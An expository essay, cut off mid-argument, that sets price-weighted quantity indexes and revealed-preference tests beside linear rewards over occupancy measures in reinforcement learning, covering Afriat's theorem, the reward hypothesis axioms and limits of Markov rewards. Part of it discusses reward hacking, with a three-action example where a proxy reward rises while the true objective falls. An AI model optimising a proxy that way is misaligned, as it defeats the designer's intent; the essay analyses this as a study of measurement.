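# When a rise in a weighted total means a real improvement: economic quantity indexes and linear rewards over policies

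## Price-weighted quantities and expected reward as the same kind of sum

A weighted total is the sum of a list of quantities, each multiplied by a weight. Economists use prices to weight quantities of goods. The best-known total of this kind is gross domestic product (GDP), the market value of what an economy produces in a year. Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. Researchers in this field multiply how often the program takes each action in each situation by the reward for taking it, then add up the results.

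In both fields, people track whether the total rises mostly because they care about something else, which we will call W. In economics, W is the welfare of a population, and in reward design it is how well a policy serves the purpose the designer had in mind. The question is whether a rise in the total means that W has risen too.

Economists have had this worry since the first national accounts. Simon Kuznets, who prepared the first official estimates of US national income, told Congress in 1934 that a nation's welfare can "scarcely be inferred from a measurement of national income", as the Center for Global Development's *Beyond GDP* (2026) recalls. *Countries Need to Look Beyond GDP* (2026), by the former leaders of Iceland and Scotland, Jakobsdóttir and Sturgeon, points out that GDP rises when loggers fell a forest or crews clean up an oil spill, but does not change when a parent looks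 after a child. Better coverage would address part of that complaint. But even if every good had a sensible price, a rise in the sum of prices times quantities would not by itself show that W had risen. Fleurbaey's *Beyond GDP* (2008), a survey of the theory behind welfare measures, notes that most of the work on total consumption addresses only whether W gets better or worse, not by how much.

### Bundles, prices and quantity indexes

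A bundle is a list of quantities of goods, written as a vector x = (x₁, …, x_N). The entries come in different units, so adding them directly makes no sense. Even when the unit is the same, the sum can lack economic meaning, as with the 10 tonnes of coal and 20 tonnes of sugar in the United Nations' *Measuring prices, volumes and productivity*. That text is a draft chapter of the international standard for national accounts, whose current edition dates from the UN Economic and Social Council's resolution *System of National Accounts 2025* (2025).

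Prices make the entries comparable. With a price vector p = (p₁, …, p_N), the value of the bundle is

p·x = p₁x₁ + p₂x₂ + … + p_N x_N.

The choice of unit doesn't affect the sum, because a price per tonne is a thousand times the price per kilogram and the quantity in tonnes is a thousandth of the quantity in kilograms. Diewert (2021), in *Consumer Price Index Theory*, calls the sum a value aggregate. He estimates that an advanced economy trades billions of distinct commodities a year, if the same good at another place or time of day counts as a different one, so some summary of this kind is unavoidable. According to the United Nations chapter, relative prices in a market should reflect both what goods cost to make and how useful they are to buyers. Any inference from prices to welfare has to start from usefulness to buyers.

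Comparing two years brings in a complication, because prices and quantities both move. Let superscripts mark the year, so that a household or a country has bundle x⁰ at prices p⁰ and later x¹ at prices p¹. The ratio of the two values, p¹·x¹ / p⁰·x⁰, mixes inflation with real change. A quantity index removes the inflation by valuing both bundles at one set of prices. There are two obvious sets to choose from:

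Laspeyres quantity index = p⁰·x¹ / p⁰·x⁰

Paasche quantity index = p¹·x¹ / p¹·x⁰

The old-weight test checks whether the Laspeyres index exceeds 1, that is, whether the later bundle is worth more at the earlier prices. The new-weight test does the same with the Paasche index and the later prices. (The names honour economists who published the matching price indexes in 1871 and 1874, though Diewert gives priority for both formulas to the now mostly forgotten Drobisch.)

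The Laspeyres and Paasche indexes can disagree about whether consumption has risen. Suppose a household buys 10 loaves of bread and 4 metres of cloth in the first year, at 1 per loaf and 5 per metre. In the second year it buys 16 loaves and 3 metres; bread still costs 1, but cloth now costs 8. Its spending rises from 30 to 40. At the old prices the second bundle is worth 31 and the first 30, so the Laspeyres index is about 1.03, a rise of 3 per cent. At the new prices the second bundle is worth 40 and the first 42, so the Paasche index is about 0.95, a fall of 5 per cent. Diewert regards the two formulas as equally plausible. The Laspeyres index is usually the higher one, as it is here. According to the United Nations chapter, this happens whenever buyers shift away from goods that have become more expensive.

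In practice, statisticians often calculate the quantity index by dividing the change in spending by a price index. The household's spending grew by a factor of 1.33. The second bundle costs 40 at the new prices and 31 at the old ones, so the price index is 1.29. Dividing 1.33 by 1.29 gives the same Laspeyres figure as before, 1.03.

### Policies, occupancy measures and returns

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) describes a household robot that earns 1 for cleaning the attic, 2 for the bedroom and 3 for the kitchen, so it earns 4 if it cleans the attic and the kitchen. This is p·x again, with rooms in place of goods. Most problems in reinforcement learning are harder because what the program does now affects the situations it meets later. In those problems, the "quantity" of an action has to cover the whole future.

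The standard model is the Markov decision process. At each step t = 0, 1, 2, … the program is in some state s and takes an action a, and the two determine the probabilities of the next state. A starting distribution gives the probability of each state at step 0. A policy is a rule giving the probability of each action in each state; a deterministic policy always takes the same action in the same state. The reward R(s, a) is a number for each state-action pair, so R is a vector of weights, like p. Discounting multiplies a reward t steps away by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is at least 0 and less than 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 ten steps ahead counts as about 0.35.

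The counterpart of the bundle is the occupancy measure d, the discounted share of time that a policy spends on each state-action pair. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, define it in a form equivalent to

d(s, a) = (1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗ P(sₜ = s, aₜ = a).

The factor 1 − γ makes the entries of d sum to 1, so d is a probability distribution. If the process stops after each step with probability 1 − γ, then d(s, a) is the probability that the program's last step was to take action a in state s. Because the entries sum to 1, a policy can increase one only by decreasing others, whereas a household that grows richer can buy more of everything.

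The return of a policy is its expected discounted reward. Scaled by the same factor 1 − γ, it equals R·d, and the proof takes two lines:

(1 − γ) E[Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ)] = (1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗ Σₛ,ₐ P(sₜ = s, aₜ = a) R(s, a)

= Σₛ,ₐ R(s, a) · [(1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗ P(sₜ = s, aₜ = a)] = R·d.

The first line writes out the expectation at each step. The second changes the order of the sums, which is valid because the rewards are bounded and γ is below 1, and the bracketed term is d(s, a). *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning* (Milosevic and Scherf, 2025) gives the same argument in more detail. Some researchers, including Skalse and colleagues, leave out the factor 1 − γ and use discounted visit counts that sum to 1/(1 − γ). This multiplies every policy's return by the same factor, so comparisons between policies don't change.

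| | Goods | Policies |
|---|---|---|
| Quantities | bundle x | occupancy measure d |
| Weights | prices p | rewards R |
| Total | value p·x | return R·d |
| Feasible set | bundles within reach | occupancy measures of some policy |
| What people care about | welfare W | true objective W |

The return is linear in d but not in the probabilities that make up the policy. Suppose a delivery robot starts at a depot, where at each step it can wait or leave, and once it has left it drives forever. With γ = 0.9 and the pairs in the order (wait, leave, drive), a robot that always waits has d = (1, 0, 0), and one that leaves at once has d = (0, 0.1, 0.9). A robot that tosses a fair coin at every step it spends in the depot has d = (1/11, 1/11, 9/11), which lies on the straight line between the other two points, ten elevenths of the way from the first to the second. If only driving earns a reward, of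 1 per step, the three returns are 0, 0.9 and about 0.82, whereas a return linear in the policy's probabilities would give the coin-tossing robot 0.45.

### The shape of the feasible set

No policy can produce just any list of shares. The robot cannot spend all its time driving, since it has to leave the depot first. Milosevic and Scherf write the restriction as one equation for each state s, with μ(s) for the probability of starting there:

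Σₐ d(s, a) = (1 − γ) μ(s) + γ Σₛ′,ₐ′ d(s′, a′) P(s | s′, a′).

The left side is the share of time spent in s. The right side is the part that comes from starting in s plus the part that flows in from state-action pairs, including those in s itself. These equations are linear in d. Together with the requirement that no share is negative, they define a convex polytope, a flat-sided shape like a triangle or a cube that can have any number of dimensions. Every point in it corresponds to some policy. In each state s the policy visits, its probability of taking action a is d(s, a) divided by the total share of s.

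The corners of the polytope are the occupancy measures of the deterministic policies. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, state that the feasible set consists of all weighted averages of these measures. *Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes* (2024) contains a proof that these measures are exactly the corners. A deterministic policy's d is zero for every action the policy does not take. If d is an average of two feasible measures, both must be zero in the same places, because shares cannot be negative. Their policies then make the same choices in every state they reach, so all three measures are equal and d is a corner. Every corner is also the single best point for some reward vector, and every reward vector has a deterministic policy among its best policies, so every corner is the measure of a deterministic policy.

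The correspondence also holds without discounting. *Lossless First-Action Menus for Linear-Reward Planning* (2026) has a version for processes that end after a fixed number of steps. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) has one for long-run averages, under the assumption that each policy settles into a single long-run pattern. In all these settings, finding the best policy for a given reward means maximising a linear function over a polytope, which standard linear programming can do.

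### True reward, proxy reward and a three-action example

So far R has been any reward, but designers rarely have the one they want. Laidlaw and colleagues describe a traffic simulator in which a few autonomous cars help to smooth the flow among human drivers. The aim is to cut total commuting time, but a designer might plausibly reward average speed instead, since higher speeds go with shorter commutes among ordinary drivers. The true reward expresses what the designer wants, when a reward can express it at all, and the proxy reward is what the designer measures or optimises in its place. In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026), the learning program receives a proxy and a reference policy to start from, but not the true reward.

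A very small example is enough to keep the two apart. There is one state and there are three actions, *a*, *b* and *c*, and after each action the program is back in the same state. The occupancy measure is then just the list of the three action probabilities, whatever the discount factor, and the feasible set is a triangle with one action at each corner. The rewards are

true reward R = (0, 3, 2)

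proxy reward R̃ = (0, 2, 3).

The true and proxy rewards both assign 0 to *a* but rank the other two in opposite orders. The reference policy is the uniform one, d = (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). Its true return is (0 + 3 + 2)/3 = 5/3, and its proxy return is (0 + 2 + 3)/3, also 5/3.

If training changes the policy from d to d′, "the total rose" means that R̃·d′ > R̃·d, and "W rose" means that R·d′ > R·d. Moving a tenth of the probability from *a* to *c* adds 0.3 to the proxy return and 0.2 to the true return. Moving a tenth from *b* to *c* adds 0.1 to the proxy return but subtracts 0.1 from the true return. Someone who can see only the proxy records both changes as improvements.

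How strong such a record is as evidence about W depends on how the weights are related to W. In the economic case, W measures the welfare of buyers, whose choices help set prices. A reward, by contrast, is written down by a designer or fitted to people's judgments, and its relation to W depends on how well this is done. The size of the change also matters. A price shows what one more loaf is worth to someone who already has a certain amount of bread, but it is a poor guide to the value of a thousand more. In the three-action example, a policy can take probability from *a* only until none is left. It also matters whether the weights change. The household's total consumption of bread and cloth rose when measured at one year's prices and fell when measured at the other's. Anyone who revises a reward halfway through training similarly has to choose between the old and new weights.

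## The revealed-preference test for goods

Prices carry information about W because buyers consider them when choosing. If a household could have afforded one bundle but bought another, it presumably preferred the one it bought. Economists call this revealed preference. Paul Samuelson built a theory of consumer behaviour on the idea in 1938, and his *Evaluation of Real National Income* (1950) applied it to comparisons of national income. The argument is simplest for a single household, with W as its own ranking of bundles, so W(x) > W(y) means the household prefers x to y.

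### The argument and its premises

The argument needs four premises:

1. There is one chooser, with one ranking of bundles.
2. The ranking is the same in both years.
3. In each year the chooser buys the best bundle it can afford at that year's prices.
4. Close to any bundle there is another that the chooser likes more. This holds whenever more of every good is better, and economists call it local non-satiation.

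Suppose the later bundle x¹ is worth more than the earlier bundle x⁰ at the new prices, so that p¹·x¹ > p¹·x⁰. The household spent p¹·x¹ in the later year, so it could have bought x⁰ again and had money left over. It bought x¹ instead, so W(x¹) is at least W(x⁰). It is strictly higher because every bundle close enough to x⁰ also cost less than the household spent, and one of those, z, is better than x⁰. The household could have bought z too, so W(x¹) ≥ W(z) > W(x⁰). A Paasche index above 1 therefore shows an improvement.

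The same argument, with the years exchanged, applies to a fall in the total at the old prices. If p⁰·x¹ < p⁰·x⁰, the household could have bought x¹ in the earlier year and had money left over, but it chose x⁰. A Laspeyres index below 1 therefore shows that the household has become worse off.

A rise at the old prices is uninformative by itself, because it means only that the household could not afford x¹ in the earlier year. Its not buying x¹ then is no evidence about whether it would have liked it. A fall at the new prices is uninformative for the same reason, since the household could not afford x⁰ in the later year. So if consumption has grown "at constant base-year prices", W may have risen or fallen.

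| Total at old prices | Total at new prices | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| up | up | better off |
| down | down | worse off |
| up | down | none |
| down | up | the premises cannot all be true |

The household that bought bread and cloth is in the third row, so its purchases do not show whether it gained or lost.

### Three moves from one starting point

Let W = x₁x₂, and let the household start with (4, 4) at prices (1, 1). It spends 8, and no other bundle costing 8 gives a W as high as 16. Now suppose it moves to one of three other bundles, each at prices that make that bundle its best choice. Those prices are proportional to (x₂, x₁), because at the best bundle the last unit of money must add the same amount to W whichever good it buys, and W rises at the rate x₂ with the first good and x₁ with the second.

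| New bundle | New prices | Old-price index | New-price index | W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 8) | (8, 1) | 9/8 = 1.125 | 16/36 ≈ 0.44 | 16 → 8 |
| (2, 9) | (9, 2) | 11/8 = 1.375 | 36/44 ≈ 0.82 | 16 → 18 |
| (3, 7) | (7, 3) | 10/8 = 1.25 | 42/40 = 1.05 | 16 → 21 |

The move to (3, 7) passes the new-weight test, and W rises. The moves to (1, 8) and (2, 9) both raise the total at the old prices and lower it at the new ones, but the first halves W and the second raises it. Knowing only whether each index is above or below 1 therefore doesn't distinguish these two moves. A larger rise at the old prices doesn't necessarily mean a higher W either, since (2, 9) has the highest old-price index of the three but a lower W than (3, 7).

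When the old-price index is exactly 1, the household could just have afforded the new bundle in the earlier year. It is therefore no better off with the new bundle, and it is worse off if the old bundle was its only best choice. Zheng (2018), in *Revealed Preference*, applies this to a sales tax whose whole revenue the government hands back to the buyer. Suppose the tax raises the price of the first good from 1 to 3. With W = x₁x₂, the household ends up buying (2, 6). It pays 4 in tax, gets 4 back, and spends 12 in all. Without the tax, (2, 6) would have cost 8, which is exactly what the household had. So the refund does not make up for the tax, and W falls from 16 to 12. The argument does not depend on a formula for W, but it leaves out any benefit from people buying less of the taxed good, such as cleaner air.

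### Contradictory indexes and the weak axiom

In the last row of the first table, the total falls at the old prices and rises at the new ones. *Revealed Price Preference* (Deb, Kitamura and colleagues, 2021) gives an example. A consumer buys (2, 1) at prices (2, 1) and pays 5, then buys (0, 2) at prices (1, 4) and pays 8. The second bundle would have cost only 2 at the first prices, so the old-price index is 0.4. The first bundle would have cost 6 at the second prices, so the new-price index is 1.33. The consumer is worse off by the old-weight test but better off by the new-weight test.

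Such purchases violate the weak axiom of revealed preference, which states that someone who buys bundle A when B is affordable never buys B when A is affordable. A consumer who satisfies all four premises cannot make these purchases, because W would have to rank each bundle above the other. The purchases therefore show that at least one premise is false, but they provide no evidence about whether the consumer gained.

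Comparing purchases two at a time does not catch every inconsistency. Zheng gives three purchases of three goods in which every pair satisfies the weak axiom:

| Prices | Bundle bought | Cost of A | Cost of B | Cost of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 3, 10) | A = (3, 1, 4) | 46 | 46 | 47 |
| (1, 1, 5) | B = (4, 4, 3) | 24 | 23 | 22 |
| (4, 3, 6) | C = (2, 5, 3) | 39 | 46 | 41 |

Suppose a buyer goes from A to B, from B to C, and from C back to A. The old-price index is 1 for the first step, 22/23 ≈ 0.96 for the second and 39/41 ≈ 0.95 for the third. By this index, the buyer would be no better off after the first step and worse off after each of the others, yet they would end with the bundle they started from.

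### Afriat's theorem

The generalised axiom of revealed preference, or GARP, rules out loops of every length. The notation a R b means that the household bought a when b cost no more, and a P b means that it bought a when b cost strictly less. GARP forbids any chain a R b R … R k that closes with k P a. Zheng's version of the weak axiom assumes a single best bundle for every budget, whereas GARP allows a household that is indifferent between two equally expensive bundles to buy one this week and the other the next.

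Any chooser who satisfies the four premises obeys GARP, since W cannot stay level or fall along the whole chain, fall again at the end, and be back where it began. The economist Sydney Afriat proved the converse in 1967. As Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024), in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*, set it out, these four statements about a finite list of purchases are equivalent:

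- Some ranking that satisfies local non-satiation accounts for all the purchases, in the sense that each bundle was at least as good as anything else affordable at the time.
- The purchases satisfy GARP.
- There are numbers uᵗ and positive numbers λᵗ, one of each for every purchase t, such that uˢ ≤ uᵗ + λᵗ pᵗ·(xˢ − xᵗ) for every pair s, t.
- Some continuous, concave and strictly increasing utility function accounts for all the purchases.

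In the third statement, uᵗ is a welfare level for purchase t, and λᵗ is what one more unit of money was worth to the household at the time. A computer can look for such numbers by linear programming. These numbers define a utility function U, where U(x) is the smallest of the values uᵗ + λᵗ pᵗ·(x − xᵗ) over all t. If the household could afford x when it made purchase t, the t-th value is at most uᵗ, so U(x) is too. The inequalities guarantee that U(xᵗ) is exactly uᵗ, so each purchase was the best available according to U.

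The inequalities also show why the new-weight and old-weight tests cannot be improved without more data. Set u⁰ = 0 for the starting bundle (4, 4). For the move to (2, 9), the inequalities require u¹ ≤ 3λ⁰ and u¹ ≥ −8λ¹. If both λs equal 1, any u¹ from −8 to 3 satisfies them, so one well-behaved utility function fits both purchases and ranks (2, 9) below (4, 4), while another fits them and ranks it above. For (3, 7), the requirements are u¹ ≤ 2λ⁰ and u¹ ≥ 2λ¹. Since λ¹ is positive, every solution ranks (3, 7) above (4, 4). In the example of Deb and colleagues, the requirements are u¹ ≤ −3λ⁰ and u¹ ≥ 2λ¹, which no u¹ can satisfy when both λs are positive.

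Data on other purchases can settle a comparison between two bundles. The old-price and new-price indexes did not settle whether the move from (4, 4) to (1, 8) was an improvement. Suppose the household also once bought (2, 6) at prices (3, 1), as it did under the sales tax. When it chose (4, 4), it could have bought (2, 6) for 8, so (4, 4) is at least as good as (2, 6). When it spent 12 on (2, 6), it could have bought (1, 8) for 11, so (2, 6) is better than (1, 8). The move from (4, 4) to (1, 8) was therefore a loss.

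### A reference consumer for 172 countries

Wu (2025), in *International Comparisons*, uses such chains to compare countries instead of years. Wu starts by restating GARP in terms of index numbers. Around any closed loop of observations, if no old-price index is above 1, then all of them must equal 1. Zheng's loop from A to B to C breaks this rule.

The data come from the 2017 round of the International Comparison Program, a United Nations project that records prices and spending around the world. Wu treats each of 173 countries as a single purchase, made up of its consumption per head in 114 categories. Wu then tests whether one "reference consumer", with fixed tastes, could have made all the purchases. Such a consumer could have made 172 of them. The exception is Montenegro, whose purchase is inconsistent only with Slovakia's. Wu puts this small violation at 1.34 per cent of the two countries'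 spending.

Wu then uses the reference consumer to put limits on the relative cost of living, which compares what it costs to reach the same standard of living in two countries. For China relative to the United States, in local currency, the classical limits are 0.63 and 4.39, and the chains of comparisons raise the lower one to 1.28. Over all pairs of countries, the range narrows by 22.1 per cent on average. Wu also checks five index formulas that economists use for international comparisons. Depending on the formula, about 88 to 97 per cent of the values fall within the new limits, and the rest miss by 3 to 5 per cent on average. This is reassuring for publishers of such indexes, though the ranges can still be wide, as China's is.

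The figure of 172 out of 173 is less impressive than it looks. Wu warns that it shows only that one set of tastes could have produced the data, not that countries share the same tastes. The test is also easy to pass when incomes are far apart, because a poor country could rarely have afforded what a rich one bought, so few loops can close. And each "purchase" is an average over millions of people, whereas the argument is about a single chooser.

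### How each premise can fail

Two people who shop from one account can together violate the weak axiom even if each buys what they like best. In the example of Deb and colleagues, one might have bought (2, 1) and the other (0, 2). Diewert (2021), in *The Economic Approach to Index Number Theory*, avoids the problem by assuming that a household of several people has consistent preferences. That assumption is much harder to defend for the population of a country.

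The test can also fail when tastes change. Suppose prices stay at (1, 1), the household's budget rises from 8 to 9, and its ranking changes from x₁x₂ to x₁x₂⁸, which gives far more weight to the second good. The household moves from (4, 4) to (1, 8). Both indexes are 1.125, which would normally show an improvement. The move is an improvement by the new ranking, but by the old ranking W has halved. The argument still holds if each choice is treated as evidence only about the tastes behind it. A rise in the index at the new prices then shows an improvement by the new tastes, and a fall in the index at the old prices shows a loss by the old tastes. Both can happen together without contradiction, so a violation of the weak axiom may be a sign of changed tastes rather than bad choices.

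A similar distinction applies when comparing people with different tastes. Zheng imagines Ian, who spends 24 dollars a day on 3 cups of coffee and 2 sandwiches, and Jing, who lives elsewhere and spends 56 yuan a day on 2 cups and 3 sandwiches. Ian's bundle would cost 54 yuan where Jing lives, so he would be better off with her prices and income. But he wouldn't necessarily like Jing's actual bundle better than his own. We can't tell whether Jing would gain from the swap, because her bundle would cost 26 dollars in Ian's town and Ian has only 24.

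The most contested premise is that people buy the best bundle they can afford. *Revealed Meta-Preferences* (Silva-Leander, 2011) formalises part of the economist Amartya Sen's criticism of it and looks for versions of revealed preference that don't require consistent maximisation. Diewert concedes that households may not have consistent preferences, but points out that they tend to buy less of a good when its price rises sharply. This is a weak defence, because a shopper who divided a budget between two goods at random would also, on average, buy less of whichever became more expensive, and we could learn nothing about W from those purchases.

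Small mistakes are easier to handle. Afriat's critical cost efficiency index measures how far purchases are from consistency. Bundle a counts as better than bundle b only if b cost less than a fraction e of what the household spent on a, and the index is the largest e at which the contradictions disappear. In the example of Deb and colleagues, e has to fall to 0.75, as if the consumer had wasted a quarter of the money. The same idea gives the new-weight test a safety margin. If a household always does at least as well as a perfect chooser could with a fraction e of its money, an improvement is certain only when the new-price index exceeds 1/e. The index of 1.05 for (3, 7) is enough to establish an improvement for a household that wastes less than about 5 per cent of its budget.

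Rationing can make the test give a wrong answer even when nobody makes a mistake. Suppose the official prices are (1, 3), but the authorities allot every household exactly (4, 4), worth 16 at those prices. Later the allotment changes to (9, 2), worth 15 at the same prices. The total has fallen, but W = x₁x₂ has risen from 16 to 18. The household had enough money for (9, 2) in the earlier period, but rationing prevented it from buying that bundle.

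The test loses less without local non-satiation. It can still show that the household is no worse off, but not that it is better off. For example, let W = min(x₁, 4) · min(x₂, 4), so that anything beyond 4 units of a good is useless. If the household goes from (4, 4) to (6, 6) at unchanged prices, both indexes are 1.5 but W stays at 16. Some version of the premise is still needed to make the theory testable because, as Dziewulski and colleagues point out, a chooser who is indifferent between all bundles could have made any purchases.

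The test also tacitly assumes that the bundle includes everything that matters to the chooser. Deb and colleagues note that outside the laboratory, data almost never cover all the goods that people consume. Diewert mentions things that money does not buy directly, such as public goods and the weather. Suppose W = x₁x₂z, where z is air quality. At the prices in the earlier table, the household moves from (4, 4) to (3, 7) while z falls from 10 to 4. It chooses the best goods it can afford in both periods, and the new-price index for goods is 1.05, but W falls from 160 to 84. The test correctly shows only that (3, 7) is better than (4, 4) in the dirtier air, where W is 84 for the first bundle and 64 for the second.

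### Sen's version, with supporting weights

Sen's *Real National Income* (1976) gives a variant of the argument that, as Fleurbaey presents it, replaces the premise about choice with the premise that preferences are convex. This means that if two bundles are both at least as good as x, so is any mixture of them.

The bundles that W ranks at least as high as x then form a set without dents, and x lies on its edge. With two goods, some straight line through x has the whole set on one side (with more goods, a plane or its equivalent does). The slope of the line gives a list of weights p, called the supporting weights of x. At these weights, every bundle at least as good as x is worth at least p·x, so any bundle worth less than p·x is worse than x.

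The old-weight and new-weight tests still work if supporting weights replace market prices. At (4, 4), W = x₁x₂ has supporting weights (1, 1), because any two positive numbers whose product is at least 16 have a sum of at least 8. In the rationing example, the official prices (1, 3) led to the wrong answer, but at the supporting weights the total rises from 8 to 11, which supports no conclusion.

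The weights can also cover things that have no market, such as air. If W = x₁x₂z, where z is air, the supporting weights at (4, 4, 10) are proportional to (5, 5, 2). At these weights, the total falls from 20 + 20 + 20 = 60 at the starting point to 15 + 35 + 8 = 58 at the later point, (3, 7, 4), which correctly shows a loss. But someone has to supply the weight of 2 for air. If they set it at 1, the total rises from 50 to 54 and no longer shows the loss. Economists who use market prices don't have to know W, because households do the weighing for them. Sen's version allows for rationing and missing markets, but whoever uses it must already know the trade-offs in W near the starting point.

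Convexity can fail too. Suppose W = x₁² + x₂², as for someone who wants plenty of one good or the other but has little use for a mixture. Then no weights support (4, 4). At weights (1, 1), for example, (6, 0) is worth 6 and (4, 4) is worth 8, but W ranks (6, 0) higher, at 36 to 32. Samuelson's version still holds for such a person, because they would never choose (4, 4) in a market. For the same reason, we cannot tell from market data whether Sen's premise is true. By Afriat's theorem, whenever purchases at fixed prices fit some non-satiated ranking, they also fit a convex one.

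### Unranked pairs and the size of a change

Fleurbaey calls the criterion very partial, and the (4, 4) example shows how large the undecided region can be. With W = x₁x₂, the old-price index of any new bundle is the arithmetic mean of its two quantities divided by 4. The new-price index is their harmonic mean, 2x₁x₂/(x₁ + x₂), divided by 4. W rises exactly when the geometric mean, √(x₁x₂), is above 4. The geometric mean always lies between the other two, so the tests are never wrong here, but they are inconclusive when the harmonic mean is at most 4 and the arithmetic mean is at least 4. These two means are further apart for more lopsided bundles. A move to (5, 5) gives 1.25 on both indexes, while a move to (1, 17) gives 2.25 at old prices and 0.47 at new prices.

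When the tests reach a conclusion, they show the direction of the change, not its size. The household would buy the same things whether W were x₁x₂ or √(x₁x₂). But the move to (3, 7) raises x₁x₂ by 31 per cent and √(x₁x₂) by 15 per cent, and no purchase could be evidence for one figure over the other.

One way to measure the size of an improvement is in money. The Allen quantity index, which Diewert describes, is the least it would cost to reach the later level of W divided by the least it would cost to reach the earlier level, both at the same prices. At the old prices, the later level costs at most p⁰·x¹, since x¹ itself reaches it. The Laspeyres index is therefore an upper limit on the Allen index at those prices. By the same reasoning, the Paasche index is a lower limit on the Allen index at the new prices. Finding the exact value requires knowing W or assuming a form for it. For W =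 x₁x₂, the Allen index is the geometric mean of the later quantities divided by 4, whatever the prices, so the move to (3, 7) is a gain of about 15 per cent.

Statisticians often use the Fisher index, the geometric mean of the Laspeyres and Paasche indexes. Diewert shows that it is exactly right for a certain flexible family of utility functions. That family includes √(x₁x₂), which ranks bundles as W does, so the Fisher index matches the Allen index in all three moves: about 0.71 for (1, 8), 1.06 for (2, 9) and 1.15 for (3, 7). But both the size of the 1.06 figure and the fact that it is above 1 depend on the assumed form of W. The same two purchases also fit other utility functions for which the move from (4, 4) to (2, 9) is a loss.

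## What the linear form assumes for goods and for policies

The old-price and new-price indexes can disagree because W is curved, whereas a weighted total is linear. If W were a weighted total with fixed weights, a household would always trade a metre of cloth for the same number of loaves, however much of each it already had. Economists call such goods perfect substitutes. The household would spend all its money on whichever good added more to W for its price. It would be indifferent between mixes only if prices were proportional to the weights. Most households buy both bread and cloth, which suggests that an extra loaf is worth less to them the more bread they have.

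For goods, then, the total at market prices is only a tangent to W. Suppose W = √(x₁x₂) and the household is at (4, 4) with prices of (1, 1). W and half the bundle's value are both 4. After a small move to (4.4, 3.8), half the value is 4.10 and W is 4.09. At (3, 7) they are 5 and 4.58, and at (1, 8) they are 4.5 and 2.83. Half the value is never below W, and the gap can become large.

### Why the return is linear

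A policy's return is linear for a different reason, namely that it is an average over what might happen. A trajectory h is the sequence of states and actions in one run, and u(h) measures how good it is. The expected value of u is the sum of P(h)·u(h) over all trajectories, which is linear in the probabilities whatever values u takes. A second loaf may be worth less than the first, but u(h) already reflects that and does not change with the policy. Raising the chance of getting a loaf from 10 to 20 per cent is therefore worth exactly as much as raising it from 80 to 90.

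If u(h) is the discounted sum of the rewards along h, its expected value is R·d up to a constant factor. With the correct R, the total then ranks policies exactly as W does. In the three-action example, where the true reward is (0, 3, 2), each 0.1 of probability moved from *a* to *b* adds 0.3 to the total. The weights are the same for the old and new policies, so a rise in the total means a rise in W for a change of any size.

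For policies, the linear form assumes that the designer ranks them by the expected value of some function u, and that u is a discounted sum of rewards that each depend only on the current state and action. Such rewards are known as Markov rewards.

### Expected utility over trajectories

The computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed that every goal can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a reward. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out what preferences would have to be like for this to be true. They consider preferences between probability distributions over trajectories and state five axioms. The first four come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of expected utility:

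- Completeness: of any two distributions, at least one is as good as the other.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Independence: mixing A and B with the same C, in the same proportions, does not change which is better.
- Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.

Preferences satisfy these four axioms exactly when they rank options by the expected value of some function u. This u is unique up to multiplication by a positive number and addition of a constant. Abel and Ho (2026) conclude in *The syntax and semantics of goals* that a reward of 7, for example, has no meaning apart from the preferences it helps to represent.

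Independence makes W linear in the probabilities, but some ordinary goals violate it. Suppose a delivery firm wants to maximize its expected earnings while keeping its expected safety score from going negative. Plan A earns 1 with a score of 0, plan B earns 3 with a score of −1, and plan C earns 0 with a score of 1. The firm prefers A to B because B breaks the safety rule. But a coin toss between B and C has expected earnings of 1.5 and an expected score of 0, while a coin toss between A and C has expected earnings of only 0.5. Both coin tosses satisfy the rule, so the firm prefers the one that includes B. Bowling and colleagues give a similar example. Independence is also doubtful as a description of people's preferences. *Expected Utility Analysis without the Independence Axiom* (Machina, 1982) cites experiments in which people systematically violate it.

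The first four axioms do not guarantee a Markov reward. We could define the reward for each step as the change in u that it brings, but this change may depend on everything that happened before. The fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference, rules that out. It requires that putting the same step t in front of two trajectories multiplies the difference in value between them by a factor γ(t), between 0 and 1, that depends only on t. Then

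u(t followed by h) = r(t) + γ(t)·u(h),

which is the usual recursion for a discounted sum. Bowling and colleagues proved that preferences satisfy all five axioms exactly when a Markov reward and a discount factor of this kind represent them. They allow the discount factor to vary from step to step, so a single fixed γ is a stronger requirement still.

Caution about risk often conflicts with the fifth axiom. In an example from the same paper, a program first receives a reward of 0 or 1 by chance, then chooses a second reward of 0 or 1. Suppose the designer scores a policy by its mean total minus three times the variance. Always choosing 1 gives a mean of 1.5 and a variance of 0.25, for a score of 0.75. Choosing the opposite of the first reward makes the total 1 every time, for a score of 1. A Markov reward cannot lead a program to this policy unless the state records the first reward.

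Skalse and Abate (2024) prove a more general result in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*. If two Markov rewards rank all conceivable trajectories alike and γ is at least 0.5, one return is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant. A designer who prefers a certain 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing might want to replace the return G with a concave function of it, such as its logarithm. By this theorem, no Markov reward has that function as its return. The restriction can be weaker in particular environments, because many of the conceivable trajectories cannot occur there.

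### Orderings that no Markov reward can express

The two conditions can fail even when nothing is uncertain. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) consider a designer who divides the deterministic policies into acceptable and unacceptable ones and wants a reward that gives every acceptable policy a higher return than any unacceptable one. They prove that for some environments and some divisions, no Markov reward does this. In one example, there are two states with two actions in each, and the acceptable policies are those that take different actions in the two states.

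The reason is easiest to see if the environment alternates between the states whatever the program does. The share of time in each state is then fixed. Let V₁₂ be the return of the policy that takes action 1 in the first state and action 2 in the second, and so on. Each return is a sum of one term for each state, so

V₁₂ + V₂₁ = V₁₁ + V₂₂.

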